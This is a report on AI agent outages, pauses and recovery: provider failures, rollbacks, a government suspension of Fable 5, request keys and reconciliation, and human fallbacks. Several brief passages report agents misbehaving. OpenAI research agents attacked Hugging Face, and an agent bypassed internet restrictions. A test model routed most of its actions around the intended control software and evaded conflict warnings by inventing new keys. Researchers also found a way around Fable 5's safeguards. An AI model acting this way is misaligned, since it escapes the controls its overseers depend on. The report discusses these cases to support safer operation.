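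Users still had some options that morning. Google had logged no Gemini incident, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, although Downdetector collected about 500 complaints about Gemini. Anthropic's list of affected models did not include Sonnet 5, which had recovered from an earlier fault at 12:56, so an agent that could switch to it may have kept working. OpenAI's incident covered parts of ChatGPT and Codex, so a company's own agent on the OpenAI API may have been unaffected.

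The University of Iowa ITS help desk told its users to try again in a few moments and to use other tools for critical tasks. That is reasonable advice for someone drafting an essay, but a tenant with a leak cannot choose which model the housing agency's agent uses and needs a phone number.

### When the deployer stops its own agent

Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries and six industries (Carey, 2026, *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*). Among organisations that had put an AI agent into live communication with customers, 74 per cent had shut one down or rolled it back because of what the survey called a governance failure (Sinch, 2026, *Production is where the real story starts*). The most common reason, at 31 per cent, was a leak of personal or other customer data. Another 22 per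 cent cited invented answers or risks to the brand, and 16 per cent said they could not trace what the agent had done.

The survey suggests that deployers often have to intervene, but it does not measure how often customers lose a service, because the question was whether a company had *ever* had to intervene with a deployed agent. A company that took one of its twenty agents offline for an afternoon would give the same answer as a company that abandoned its only agent. A rollback may also restore last week's version, which customers might not notice.

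Among organisations that called their safeguards fully mature, the figure was 81 per cent. Sinch thinks they monitor their agents better and therefore catch more failures. That is plausible, but some may have improved their safeguards because an agent failed, or they may run more agents. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Sinch also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells communications infrastructure. Its chief product officer said in ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* that engineers spend their time building safety systems, many of which their "communications infrastructure should be providing".

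The survey names no companies, so it does not show what customers did while an agent was off. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is better documented. After some of the agents it was running in research attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for certain tasks, including those that could execute code. Customers could apparently carry on as before. The technology site tbreak reported that OpenAI's service in the United Arab Emirates kept running during the two-week training pause announced in August.

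OpenAI then set a time limit for deciding whether to pause. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious breach is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation, as Forlini (2026) also reports. A housing agency could use the same rule for repair closures. Its telephone desk would then have up to an hour to prepare, unlike in an outage, which comes without warning.

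### When the developer withdraws a model

Retirement is the most predictable reason a model becomes unavailable. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, and software that still requested them by name would get an error, according to Claude Marketplaces. Newer Claude models remained available, so a deployer that had tested one could carry on by changing the model name in its settings. A deployer that had missed the notice would face what looked like a sudden outage, which would last until it switched models.

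A safety pause could come with much less notice. In late September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Inference means running a trained model, which happens both when a customer's agent looks up a record and when OpenAI runs its own experiments.

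It is unclear whether this pause reached customers. The wording is broad enough to include them, but an internal pause seems more likely because press reports described a pause in training, and OpenAI's earlier pause of inference applied to its research clusters. A deployer that used one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time could check its logs for failed tool requests, although a failure might have had another cause.

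### The government order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, the company received a US export control directive. The order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

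Americans also lost access, although the order did not mention them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A status notice went up about three and a half hours after the order arrived, judging by the time in Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).

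Software using Fable 5 lost access abruptly. The programmer Simon Willison recorded one last successful request before the API began to return a "not found" error, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models through a single gateway, also suspended Fable 5 for all its users, so reaching the model through another company did not protect developers from losing it.

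All other Anthropic models stayed available. According to Claude Marketplaces, new sessions in Anthropic's own products used the customer's default model or the older Opus 4.8, while API requests that named Fable 5 failed. A person who opened a new chat could therefore keep working, perhaps with slightly worse answers, but a company's agent would stop unless someone had programmed it to try another model.

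The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later said less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. This is one side's account of the dispute. Deployers had no part in it and could not have shortened it.

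The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers.

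The model also came back with a new, stricter filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The same requests could therefore have produced different results, so deployers would have been wise to test their agents again before switching them back on.

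Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have built much that depended on it. If it had been running thousands of companies' agents for a year, the same order would have done far more damage.

### Hours, weeks or for good

If the housing agent's 600 requests a day are spread over twelve hours, a three-hour outage holds up 150 of them. Most can wait until the agent returns and clears them, so the agency mainly has to find the few that are urgent. An 18-day stop leaves 10,800 requests, which would take one officer 270 days at 40 requests a day. The agency can't wait that long, so a different model is worth testing even if that takes several days. If the developer has retired the model for good, the agency needs a permanent replacement, but with enough notice it can run both models side by side before the old one is withdrawn.

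Staff often can't tell at the start which kind of stop they face. Three days into the Fable 5 suspension, customers still had no date for its return. If the agency has already written down how long each function can go without the agent, such as four hours for repairs, staff can stop waiting after that time and treat the agent as gone.

Losing one model is usually easier to handle than losing a provider, because the same account and software connection will often work with an older model. If the whole provider fails, the agency needs a contract with another provider and an agent it has tested on that provider's model. A second provider helps only if the two rarely fail together. If each of two providers were down 0.5 per cent of the time and their failures were unrelated, both would be down at once for about three minutes in 90 days. But on 3 September, Claude and Grok both had problems at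 the same time for two hours and 46 minutes.

That morning is a good reason not to count on the three minutes, although one morning can't prove that the two providers' failures are linked, and not every request failed. In ITPro, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advises companies to trace the infrastructure their AI providers depend on. Notebookcheck warns that this is hard to do from outside, so a deployer would have to ask both providers which data centres they share before paying for the second.

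## What becomes of unfinished work when an agent is paused?

When an agent stops in the middle of the day, some of its tasks are complete, others have not begun, and a few are half-finished. The half-finished tasks cause most of the trouble. The agent may have changed one record but not the matching one, or asked a bank to pay somebody and stopped before the bank replied. The number of half-finished tasks depends partly on how staff stop the agent.

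### Ways to stop an agent

Suppose a tenant moves to another of the housing agency's flats, and the agent transfers her $900 deposit by taking it out of the old tenancy's account and then paying it into the new one. If the manager stops the agent between these two steps, the deposit is in neither account, and the tenant may not get her keys. Letting the agent finish would take another second. But if the manager is stopping the agent because it has been picking the wrong accounts, finishing would put the deposit in a stranger's account.

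| Form of stop | Work in progress | Safer when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new tasks | The agent finishes everything it has started | The agent works properly and the stop is for maintenance or a change of model | Long tasks may run for hours |
| Finish the current step | The agent completes one step and waits | An interrupted step would leave records that contradict each other | One more action goes out |
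| Freeze at once | Everything stops where it is | The next action could do serious or permanent harm | Staff have to repair half-finished steps |
| Withdraw permissions | The agent keeps running without certain tools | Only one function is faulty | Tasks that need the missing tool fail partway |
| Shut down | The agent's program ends | An attacker may control the agent | Anything the agent had not saved is gone |

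None of these recalls a request the agent has already sent. If the payment company received an instruction a second before the freeze, it will still pay.

Engineers have to decide in advance where a step ends. For the deposit, taking the money out and paying it in should count as one step. If both accounts are in the agency's own database, the database can group the two changes into a transaction, which guarantees that either both happen or neither does. If the accounts are at two different banks, the agency has no such guarantee.

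Tests suggest that the middle of a step is the worst moment to stop. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents at chosen points in simulated office tasks and then let them try to recover. On the four tasks with several parts, such as restructuring a database, agents that simply tried again recovered in 77 per cent of trials when the fault came before anything had changed, in none when it came during the change, and in 43 per cent when the change had gone through but the confirmation never arrived.

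When the agent checked the outside system before trying again, that last figure rose to 26 per cent, but all the successes came from one of the four tasks. In another task, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked the agent's next attempt. Sah and colleagues tested sudden faults, not deliberate pauses. A manager can avoid the worst of these cases by letting the current step finish, unless she is worried about that step itself.

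### Where to put the pause control and the log

An agent may not send its actions by the route its designers intended. In a small test, Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, gave a model software to send its actions through. Of its 823 requests to change something, the model sent 503 by another route, though only 11 of those succeeded. When they blocked the other route, no request got past the software.

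The housing agency's pause control belongs in a similar place, the gateway software that carries the agent's requests to the payment and repair systems. Closing the gateway stops further actions even if the agent doesn't respond to an instruction to stop.

The control also has to work while other systems are failing. *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion analysis in Eurasia Review, points out that an agent, its override and the backup application may all depend on the same login service. If the manager needs a code from her work email to open the control panel, she can't pause the agent when email is down. She needs another way to open the panel, or the phone number of an engineer who has one.

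The gateway is also a good place to keep the action log. An agent that keeps its own log may crash after sending a payment but before recording it, and a faulty agent may record something that never happened. The gateway can record each request before forwarding it and add the reply when it arrives, so a request without a reply shows up as uncertain. A log of only completed actions would omit that request, and staff would assume the agent had never sent it.

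### Saved states, request keys and compensating actions

A saved state records how far the agent had got so that it can resume from there, but the record can be out of date. If the agent saves its state after the 200th payment and stops after the 250th, resuming from the saved state sends 50 payments again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem in several recent recovery systems. The remedy is to record which actions have already gone out, but none of the systems the paper covers removes the need to check with the outside services.

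A request key is a unique code that software attaches to an action so that the receiving service carries it out only once. A payment company, for example, stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the company returns the first result and does not pay again. Engineers call this an idempotency key. They used it long before AI agents because any network can lose a reply.

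The service has to record the key, the cost and the result in one operation to avoid counting the same charge twice. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a draft payment method in which the service adds a charge to the customer's total before it sends its reply. If the reply is lost and the agent tries again without a stable key, the service can add the charge a second time.

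Keys can also expire. In the *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) design, a service recognises a repeated key for 24 hours by default. If the housing agency pauses its agent on Friday afternoon and restarts it on Monday, such a service would treat every repeated request as new.

How software creates the key matters for the same reason. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the period in which it happens. That suits a retry a few seconds later. After a long pause, the period will have changed, and so will the identity if the agency has switched to a replacement agent. The same refund would then get a different key, and the tenant could be paid twice. A key based on the refund's case number would stay the same.

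A compensating action offsets a step that can't be undone. The agency can follow a mistaken letter with a correction. If it can't recall a payment, it can recover the money through a later bill, though this is hard on a tenant who has already spent it. The idea comes from the saga pattern, a 1987 database technique that breaks a long job into smaller ones and pairs each with an action that offsets it.

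*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the technique to agents. When an action fails, the software retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for another way to do it. If that fails too, it works back through a log of completed actions and offsets them, starting with those that depend on others. At the housing agency, it would cancel the plumber's visit before the repair order for that visit. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so whoever approves an action can first see how to reverse it.

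Staff cannot adequately offset some actions, such as disclosing a tenant's address to a violent former partner. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether staff can offset them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. When an action cannot be fully undone, the Government of Canada recommends a legal review of whether an agent should do the task.

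### How often does recovery go wrong?

Trofimov and Novikov studied failures that agents caused themselves. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, email, payment and other apps in which agents act by writing short programs. If a program fails on its third action, the first two have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the program and runs it again.

In a sample of 143 such failures with a clear outcome, 30 recoveries caused harm. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the rate is about 25 per cent, with a margin of error from 16 to 34 per cent. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. The others deleted a user's data or made a new error, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. The harm remained when the run ended in all 30 cases.

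A monitor that looked only for repeated requests would have found 75 per cent of the duplications, but only 41 per cent of all the harm in the wider sample. Staff who check an agent's work after a restart should therefore look for duplicates and also compare the records with what the agent was supposed to do.

Trofimov and Novikov also tried letting the model choose its own request keys. In a pilot with 17 cases, this did not detectably reduce harm, because the model tended to create a new key for the same action. Three times, the software warned of a conflict over work that was already complete, and each time the model bypassed the warning by creating a new key. Ordinary software should create the keys instead.

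Keys created from the content of each request could have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases, most of them harmless until then, the keys would also have matched actions that the task required. For instance, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again.

More than half of the 143 failures came from one model in a single set-up, nearly all involved the shopping app, and few of the sampled runs used models from 2026. A housing agent's rate could therefore be much higher or lower.

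*UndoBench* shows that retrying an action safely depends heavily on the receiving service. In the main study, two small models completed 84 per cent of office tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53 per cent of trials. Attaching request keys lowered this only to 45 per cent, because three of the twelve simulated services were set up to use them.

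Sah and colleagues then tested two newer and better commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, but the problem remained. Gemini duplicated actions in 66 per cent of trials when it just tried again. When all twelve services honoured the keys, duplicates fell to zero and the recovery rate rose from 33 to 97 per cent. Before signing a contract, the housing agency should ask its payment company whether it honours request keys and for how long.

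The 97 per cent figure comes from twelve simulated tasks with one fault each, so real services will probably do worse. Sah and colleagues also created their keys from the content of requests, assuming that two identical requests within a task mean the same action. The shopping carts in the other study show that this assumption can fail.

There is still little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and other data over time, found that only 27 included any way to roll back changes. None reported how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, or what it cost.

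### Four hundred refunds

Suppose the housing agency has overcharged 400 tenants by $50 each and asks its agent to issue the refunds. Staff pause the agent after it has sent 250 refund requests to the payment company and received 230 confirmations. So 230 refunds are done, 20 are uncertain and 150 have not begun.

For each of the 20 requests, the payment company may have paid and sent a confirmation that got lost, may still be processing the request, or may never have received it. The agent's records look the same in all three cases.

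| How the agent restarts | Requests it sends | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| It sends every refund that has no confirmation, with new keys or none | 170 | 20 tenants get $50 twice, and the agency loses $1,000 |
| It treats every request it sent as paid | 150 | 20 tenants get nothing |
| It resumes from a state saved after the 200th request, without the old keys | 200 | 50 tenants get $50 twice, and the agency loses $2,500 |
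| Staff first check the 20 by request key | 150, plus any that never arrived | No double payments, if the payment company's records are complete |

Reconciliation identifies which unconfirmed refunds are actually unpaid. The two are easy to confuse, which makes the blind restart in the first row tempting. Staff take the 20 request keys from the gateway's log and ask the payment company what happened to each. Suppose it has paid 14, is still processing two and has no record of four. Staff mark the 14 as done, wait for the company to finish the two, and put the four back on the list. The agent then has 154 refunds to send.

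The agent should resend the four with their original keys. If one of the first requests was only delayed and arrives later, the payment company will recognise the key and pay only once. If the company honours keys and still has them on file, the agent could safely resend all 20 without anyone checking. But if the pause lasts longer than the company keeps its keys, resending all 20 would risk 20 double payments.

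If the payment company doesn't support keys, staff have to match names, amounts and dates against the bank statement. This takes longer, and staff can miss a duplicate or cancel a payment that is owed. For example, a tenant whom the agency overcharged by $50 in both May and June is owed two $50 refunds, but a clerk looking for duplicates might cancel the second.

Work that people do during the pause has to go into the same record. Suppose an officer pays five of the 150 waiting tenants by hand because they need money for food. She has to enter the payments under the refunds' case numbers so that the agent can skip them. If she only notes them in her own spreadsheet, the agent will pay those five tenants again on Monday.

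Reconciliation shows whether each payment happened, but not whether it was correct. If staff paused the agent because it was refunding the wrong amounts, they also need to check all 230 confirmed refunds. Details for the 150 may also be out of date, since a tenant could have closed her bank account or moved away while the agent was off.

The agency can test this before it buys the agent. Eurasia Review suggests asking the vendor to simulate an order that a supplier accepts without sending a confirmation. An employee verifies the order another way, and the vendor then reconnects the agent. The test succeeds if the next shift can tell what happened and the agent completes exactly one purchase.

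### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

A large outage of Microsoft 365 shows what a careful return to service can look like. The office software, which includes Outlook email and Teams meetings, failed at 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 and recovered at 16:10 the next day. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down Again?* takes these times from Microsoft's preliminary report. Some customers then waited longer while Microsoft delivered a backlog of email.

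Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused the outage. According to its executive Charles Lamanna, as reported in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), a July update had left a hidden defect in the servers that connect users to the service. About 15 hours before the failure, Teams switched to those servers from another system, which added to their load. Nearly 14 per cent of their capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. The switch was a normal safety measure and worked as intended, but it helped to bring down the servers it relied on.

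The outage affected AI services. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported trouble with the connectors that link their products to Microsoft 365, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026). An agent sending emails through such a connector at the time could have left some of them in an uncertain state, like the 20 refunds.

Microsoft had warned that servers it restarted could stop responding again as soon as they received traffic. In a statement quoted in Axadle's *Microsoft says network capacity upgrade caused outage*, the company said it had restored services gradually and checked that they were stable at each stage, although this took longer.

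Hamilton City Council in New Zealand waited even longer to restore its online services. On 13 November, residents could pay a bill at the council's counter but not online, and they could not submit certain applications, according to Eurasia Review. The Russian news site Life.ru also reports, in *Сбой Microsoft парализовал работу госучреждений Новой Зеландии*, that the council switched off online payments and building applications while it continued to serve people in person. Eurasia Review reports that the council kept its online services closed through the weekend, reopened them one by one after checks, and had them running again by the afternoon of Monday 16 November.

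Microsoft's recovery time was 5:10 on Saturday morning in New Zealand, so the council took more than two days longer. Eurasia Review does not describe the checks. A council in that position would at least want to know which payments went through before the failure, because a resident who sees no receipt may well pay again. The delay inconvenienced people who wanted to pay on Sunday, but the council could tell them when its own services were ready instead of relying on Microsoft's announcement.

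Brazil's courts had a different problem. Their electronic filing systems kept running, but lawyers could not log in to file documents because the emails containing their login codes did not arrive. A status page for the filing system alone would have shown no fault. *STF suspende prazos processuais após pane em serviços da Microsoft* (Correio Braziliense, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court said its other systems worked normally and its judgments continued.

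At the request of the national bar association, the National Council of Justice suspended procedural deadlines nationwide for 12 and 13 November. The count resumed on Monday 16 November. Rondônia Dinâmica's *Após mobilização do Sistema OAB com apoio da OAB RO, CNJ suspende* (2026) identifies the order as Portaria 551/2026. The order also lets judges consider cases that the suspension does not cover, if there is proof that the outage affected them.

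The order spared lawyers from requesting thousands of separate extensions. But the president of the council didn't sign it until the second day, so a lawyer whose deadline expired on Thursday night didn't know that night whether the court would excuse her. The housing agency could avoid this uncertainty by publishing a rule in advance, for example that deadlines move to the next working day whenever its forms or logins fail for more than two hours.

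On 17 November, Microsoft began giving some customers access to Copilot Autopilot, an agent with its own identity, memory and tools that follows up on recurring work. If agents like it become common, a similar outage could leave many customers with half-finished tasks to sort out, as well as delayed email.

### Conditions for a restart

Before the housing agent sends another refund, the agency should know why the agent stopped. How much the agency needs to know depends on the cause. After an outage at the provider, it may be enough to establish that the fault lay outside the agent and is over. Microsoft published its preliminary report three days after service returned, and few customers could have waited that long. If the agent itself was paying the wrong people, the repaired version first has to pass a test on the refunds the old one got wrong.

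The records also need to be in order, but one unresolved case need not delay the others. If the payment company is still processing two refunds, staff can block the agent from working on those two and let it work on the rest.

The agency can then restore the agent's permissions in steps. At first the agent might only read the records and draft the remaining refunds. Next it could send ten, with an officer approving each, and wait until all ten appear correctly at the bank. After that it could send 40, and then the rest. Small batches limit the damage if the repair has not worked. They also protect the other systems from a sudden rush, which was the danger with Microsoft's restarted servers.

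One named person should decide on each step. For refunds, the finance manager is a better choice than the engineer who fixed the fault, because she is responsible for the money and is less likely to assume that the repair worked. A green light on the provider's status page shows only that the connection is back. She should write down what she checked and which permissions she returned, so that the evening shift knows. She also needs to be free to say no, even when the queue is growing.

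The tenants need to hear what happened to their own cases, though those with a confirmed refund may need no message. The agency should tell the 20 whose refunds are uncertain early on that it is checking and that they need not apply again, because a second application could cause the double payment that the request keys were meant to prevent. Those still waiting should get a new date.

People whose deadlines fall during the pause need to know whether those deadlines have moved. The simplest approach is to give everyone an extension and let people ask for more time if it doesn't cover their case. The Brazilian order requires proof that the outage affected the case. But a tenant who missed the rebate deadline because her login code never arrived shouldn't have to prove that the agency's email was down, since the agency can check that itself.

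## How does the work continue without the agent?

While its agent is off, the housing agency can pass the work to another AI model, to software with fixed rules, or to people, and postpone the rest. It can set a new deadline for a tenant's late application, but somebody needs to take a report of a leaking ceiling the same day.

### Four kinds of fallback

| Fallback | Cost | Speed | What the service loses | Failures it may share with the agent |
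|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Low per task, plus regular testing | Minutes if staff have tested it, days if not | Consistency, since similar cases may get different answers | Data centres, logins, software tools, wrong records |
| Fixed rules or forms | Low once built | Immediate | Any understanding of unusual cases | Logins, databases, mistakes in the rules |
| People | Highest | Quick for a few cases, slow for many | Speed and night-time cover | Logins, records, telephones, power |
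| Deferral with deadlines extended | Almost nothing for the organisation | Immediate | Time, at the affected person's expense | The system that sends notices |

Another model comes closest to replacing the agent, because it can read free text and use the same tools. It is the natural choice when a developer withdraws one model and leaves the rest running. It won't help if the fault lies in something both models use, such as the software that labels bank payments. The agency also has to know how the standby model behaves before relying on it. It could run 200 old cases with answers checked by its officers through the standby every month.

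Fixed rules are more predictable. If a tenant ticks a box on a web form to report water near electrical fittings, the system can text the on-call plumber. But a tenant with a bulging ceiling may go to the bottom of the list if the form has no box for it and they tick "damp" instead. For rebates, a short program could approve households whose payslips put them well below the income limit and leave everyone else for an officer. A program that can only approve will never wrongly refuse anyone, though it may grant some rebates it shouldn't. Somebody also has to maintain the rules. If the income limit rises every July and nobody updates the program, it will apply an old limit when the agency needs it.

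People can deal with the bulging ceiling and most other things that nobody foresaw, but they often depend on more of the systems around the agent than a manager realises. For example, an officer who sees rebate records only on a screen that the agent fills in can't work once the agent is off.

Deferring decisions is easy for the agency because the financial strain falls on tenants. A household waiting for a rebate has to find the money elsewhere, even if the agency later backdates the decision. The agency can at least leave existing rebates in place until someone can review them. The postponed work still has to be done later, on top of the usual load.

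If the agent is paused for three hours, a sensible plan might be to handle leaks and heating by telephone, take other repair requests through a form, and defer rebates. If the pause lasts several weeks, the agency would also need the second model.

### A fallback that exists only on paper

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a method for financial firms, mainly in the UK, to decide which AI systems need a fallback and how much to invest in it. The method starts from the difference between a trustworthy system and a resilient service. A bank's model can be accurate, fair and well documented, but the bank may still have no way to serve its customers when the model's provider fails.

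UK financial regulators already require firms to identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption they could accept. Firms must stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby points out that these rules cover any AI system that supports an important service, so a British bank that uses an agent for one has a legal duty to stay within its tolerance. The housing agency has no such duty, but its four-hour limit for repairs works the same way.

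Under the framework, an organisation:

1. lists the AI components behind each important service, including those inside products it has bought
2. rates how critical each component is and how easily the service could do without it
3. extends the impact tolerance to cover wrong output as well as downtime
4. sets up a fallback and practises using it
5. adds up how much it depends on each provider across all its services.

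For the second step, Shelby calls a component "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could switch to a reduced or manual version in time, and "irreducible" if it has no workable fallback. A critical, irreducible component needs the board's attention, an exit plan and engineering work to make it replaceable. A critical component with a fallback needs regular rehearsals. Less critical components need only monitoring, but staff should check that they don't gradually become part of something critical.

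The third step addresses faults that an uptime monitor would miss. An agent may respond promptly all day while closing the wrong repair requests. The agency would have to decide in advance how many wrong closures in a sample of 100 would trigger the fallback. Shelby acknowledges that this monitoring is harder when a firm uses an outside provider's model, because the model may change without notice.

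Shelby's central claim is that a fallback "that is documented but not resourced is not a control". People count as a fallback only if the organisation staffs the manual process, the staff remain competent, and the process is used often enough to stay workable. In one of Shelby's examples, a contact centre can take over from a customer service assistant. The firm is then tempted to cut the contact centre, which would leave the assistant close to irreducible with no change to the software. In another, a firm starts screening payments with a machine-learning model instead of a rules engine and scraps the engine, so it has nothing to go back to.

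Shelby proposes the framework and illustrates it with three stylised examples, but doesn't test whether firms that use it recover faster. The ratings are qualitative, so a manager who wants to avoid paying for a fallback can rate a component as less critical than it is. The claim about resources also seems slightly too strong, because a desk with a third of the staff it needs can't replace the agent but may still be able to take every report of a leak.

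### How many people does it take?

Suppose a large landlord gets 120 contacts an hour, each of which would take an officer six minutes on average. Its agent resolves 75 per cent of them, and the other 30 go to five officers. These contacts amount to three hours of work for every hour on the clock, so five officers should be plenty. But contacts arrive unevenly, and some people still have to wait. The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang, estimates for how long. It uses these quantities:

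- λ (lambda) is the number of contacts per hour that need a person, here 30
- μ (mu) is the number one officer can finish in an hour, here 10
- N is the number of officers, here 5
- a = λ/μ is the load, or how many officers the work would keep constantly busy, here 3.

The chance that someone has to wait, C, is:

C = X / (S + X)

where X = (aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − a)

and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

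N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. Here X is about 5.06 and S about 16.38, so C is 0.236, and nearly one person in four has to wait. The mean wait, W, counts everyone, including those who get through at once:

W = C / (Nμ − λ)

The denominator of that fraction is the officers' spare capacity, 50 − 30 = 20 contacts an hour. Dividing 0.236 by 20 gives 0.0118 hours, or about 43 seconds.

When the landlord pauses the agent, λ rises to 120 and the load to 12. Twelve officers could keep up only if they were never idle. But they will be idle when few calls come in, and they can't make up that time later, so the queue would have no stable length.

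| Agent | Officers | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 5 | 24% | 43 seconds |
| Paused | 12 | No stable value | The queue keeps growing |
| Paused | 13 | 70% | About 4 minutes |
| Paused | 14 | 48% | 87 seconds |
| Paused | 15 | 32% | 38 seconds |

The last two officers cut the wait by about 85 per cent, which is why planning from averages alone goes wrong. The formula assumes that contacts arrive independently, that their lengths follow a particular random pattern, and that nobody gives up waiting. The result also depends heavily on how fast officers work. If officers who are out of practice need eight minutes instead of six, the load rises to 16, and even fifteen officers cannot keep up.

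If the landlord has only its five usual officers, they finish 50 contacts an hour while 120 arrive. Someone who calls 11 minutes after the pause begins waits longer than the 15 minutes in California's AB 1609. After three hours, 210 people are waiting if nobody has given up.

When the agent returns, the officers again get 30 new contacts an hour and have room for 20 old ones, so they need 10.5 hours to clear the backlog by themselves. If the agent can also take the waiting contacts and resolves 75 per cent of them, the officers can clear the remaining 53 or so in roughly 2.6 hours. Both times would be longer if the same officers also have to reconcile the agent's unfinished tasks.

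### Waymo's blackout in San Francisco

Requests for help often arrive together, because one event can trigger hundreds of them from people or machines. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

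The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), some lights had failed by noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

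Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96 per cent of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

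The effects on emergency services were serious even with the lower number. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services, including by delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A state law requires that, by 1 July 2026, first responders be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

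Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points to another possible cause, the loss of mobile networks in the blackout. A car without a connection can't get help, however many people are on duty. Waymo blames the number of requests. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because phone masts with backup batteries can also fail hours into a power cut.

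KQED reports that Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43. That could be ample on a normal day. If each car sent one request an hour and each request took 30 seconds to answer, 25 operators would be busy. But if 800 cars in a blackout each sent a request every five minutes, those cars alone would need 80 operators. These request rates are invented. Waymo's representatives declined to discuss the ratio of operators to vehicles at a city hearing in March, according to SFCTA.

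Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask for confirmation less often, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This is probably more effective than hiring staff for a rare surge, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote staff used to tell a car not to go, which neither of Waymo's accounts reports.

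The housing agency could face the same kind of surge if a burst water main led 300 tenants to call at once. A recorded message that names the affected streets and says when the water will return would answer most callers' questions and leave officers free to help tenants whose flats are flooding.

### Can the staff still do the work?

The staffing calculation assumed that an officer still knows how to do the agent's work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days, and analyses ten people's diaries and interviews. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take. Some accepted lower-quality work, and others abandoned tasks or put them off until they could use a model again. Asking colleagues for help felt like imposing on them, although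 some participants found people more helpful than the models.

One junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". A student said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment due that week. But people also reported understanding their work better and feeling more ownership of it.

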